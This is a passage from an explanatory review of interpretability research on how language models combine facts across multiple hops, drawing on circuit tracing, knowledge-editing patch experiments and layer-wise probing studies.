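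These experiments cover only one hop, so they don't show how the mechanisms combine in a chain. Position can't entirely replace token matching in a chain, because only the shared b connects a→b to b→c, so the model has to compare the two occurrences of b at some point. It could do this when it processes the second pair, as in the parallel account, or after the query, as in the serial account, and use positions for the rest.

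Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the token match weakened as they inserted more filler text between the groups. This might help explain why 500 unrelated tokens removed most of the two-hop ability in *Physics of Language Models*, although nobody has tested this connection.

### Facts stored in the weights

When a model has to recall both facts from its weights, an induction head has nothing in the context to match. The model may still take the hops in order, using the result of the first to retrieve the second fact.

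When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's circuit-tracing study (2025) found an internal step that represented Texas, which the researchers could manipulate. The model combined Texas with the idea of a capital to reach Austin. The researchers found this path with a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret, then checked it by suppressing the corresponding features in the original model. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model used both paths at the same time, and its correct answer would be the same with either.

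One way to exclude such shortcuts is to teach the model new facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that did this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on invented facts, the models failed to combine two of them, but they could combine an invented fact with one they knew before fine-tuning. So the models could make two hops from memory, but only with some pairs of the facts they had learned.

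*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) studies models in which researchers have edited facts, such as a person's country of citizenship. Such a model can often state the new country but fails to use it when asked about that country's head of state. The form in which the model stores the new fact may explain this failure. In 25–56% of their errors, models edited with two common methods answered with the country itself, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a person.

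The researchers then changed only the intermediate result. They replaced the hidden state of the last token in the prompt's description of the country, at one layer. The replacement came from the unedited model processing a neutral sentence about the new country. On 213 questions that were difficult for the edited models, success rose from 21–28% to 54–55% for Qwen2.5, 35–45% for Llama 3 and 45–51% for Qwen3. When the researchers instead inserted a hidden state for the old country or an unrelated one, success was at most 20%.

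They also tested the reverse by putting the old country back in models edited so that the new country had the right form from the start. This reduced success from 51–53% to 12–31%, which is strong evidence that the second hop reads the intermediate entity at that position and uses it to retrieve the answer. Even with the new country in the right form, about half of the questions still failed, so the form of the intermediate result can't be the only problem.

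Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in a model trained from scratch. Its upper layers couldn't use a correct intermediate entity if the second fact had never been part of a training chain. In the buffer account, which concerns pairs in the prompt, the first hop likewise has to leave its result in a form the second can use, although there the second hop matches a token instead of recalling a fact.

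Changing part of the intermediate result has less predictable effects. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text. With a Canadian flag in the picture, an intervention on the components that represented the country changed the answer from Ottawa to Athens. In a longer chain, changing Denmark to Jamaica changed the answer from Copenhagen's airport code to SIN instead of Kingston's code, KIN. Changing the next intermediate concept as well gave better control, and replacing the whole internal state produced the intended answer every time. The country influences the result, but the later steps also depend on parts of the internal state that the narrower interventions left unchanged.

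If the hops occur in order, the intermediate entities should appear in earlier layers than the answer. In models trained from scratch on synthetic facts, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* found this order for up to four hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same order in two pretrained models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions about real facts. It used Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue the text. If the continuation names an entity, the hidden state presumably contained information about it.

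They considered only questions that the model answered correctly and whose individual facts it also knew. For Llama 3, the average first layers at which an entity became readable were:

| Number of hops | First intermediate entity, at the subject of the question | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On two-hop questions, the intermediate entity becomes readable before the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions, the answer becomes readable before the entity from which the model should have derived it. Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't generally work through the chain hop by hop. They propose that the early layers recall many facts related to the question, including some from late in the chain, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer from these facts.

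The averages support this less consistently for GPT-J. On its four-hop questions, the first intermediate entity became readable at layer 5.37 on average and the answer at layer 9.47, although there were just 42 such questions. An early trace of the answer also doesn't show that the model has completed the chain. If a question asks for a language, "English" is a likely candidate before the model has worked out whose language it is. Such a trace can exist even if the model also recalls the same answer more slowly, step by step, much like the direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

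Detkov and colleagues tried to exclude some of these shortcuts by removing every chain in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain. The models' low scores for recall from memory are for the remaining questions. So the models rarely complete a chain of four or more facts from memory in a single pass without help from direct associations.
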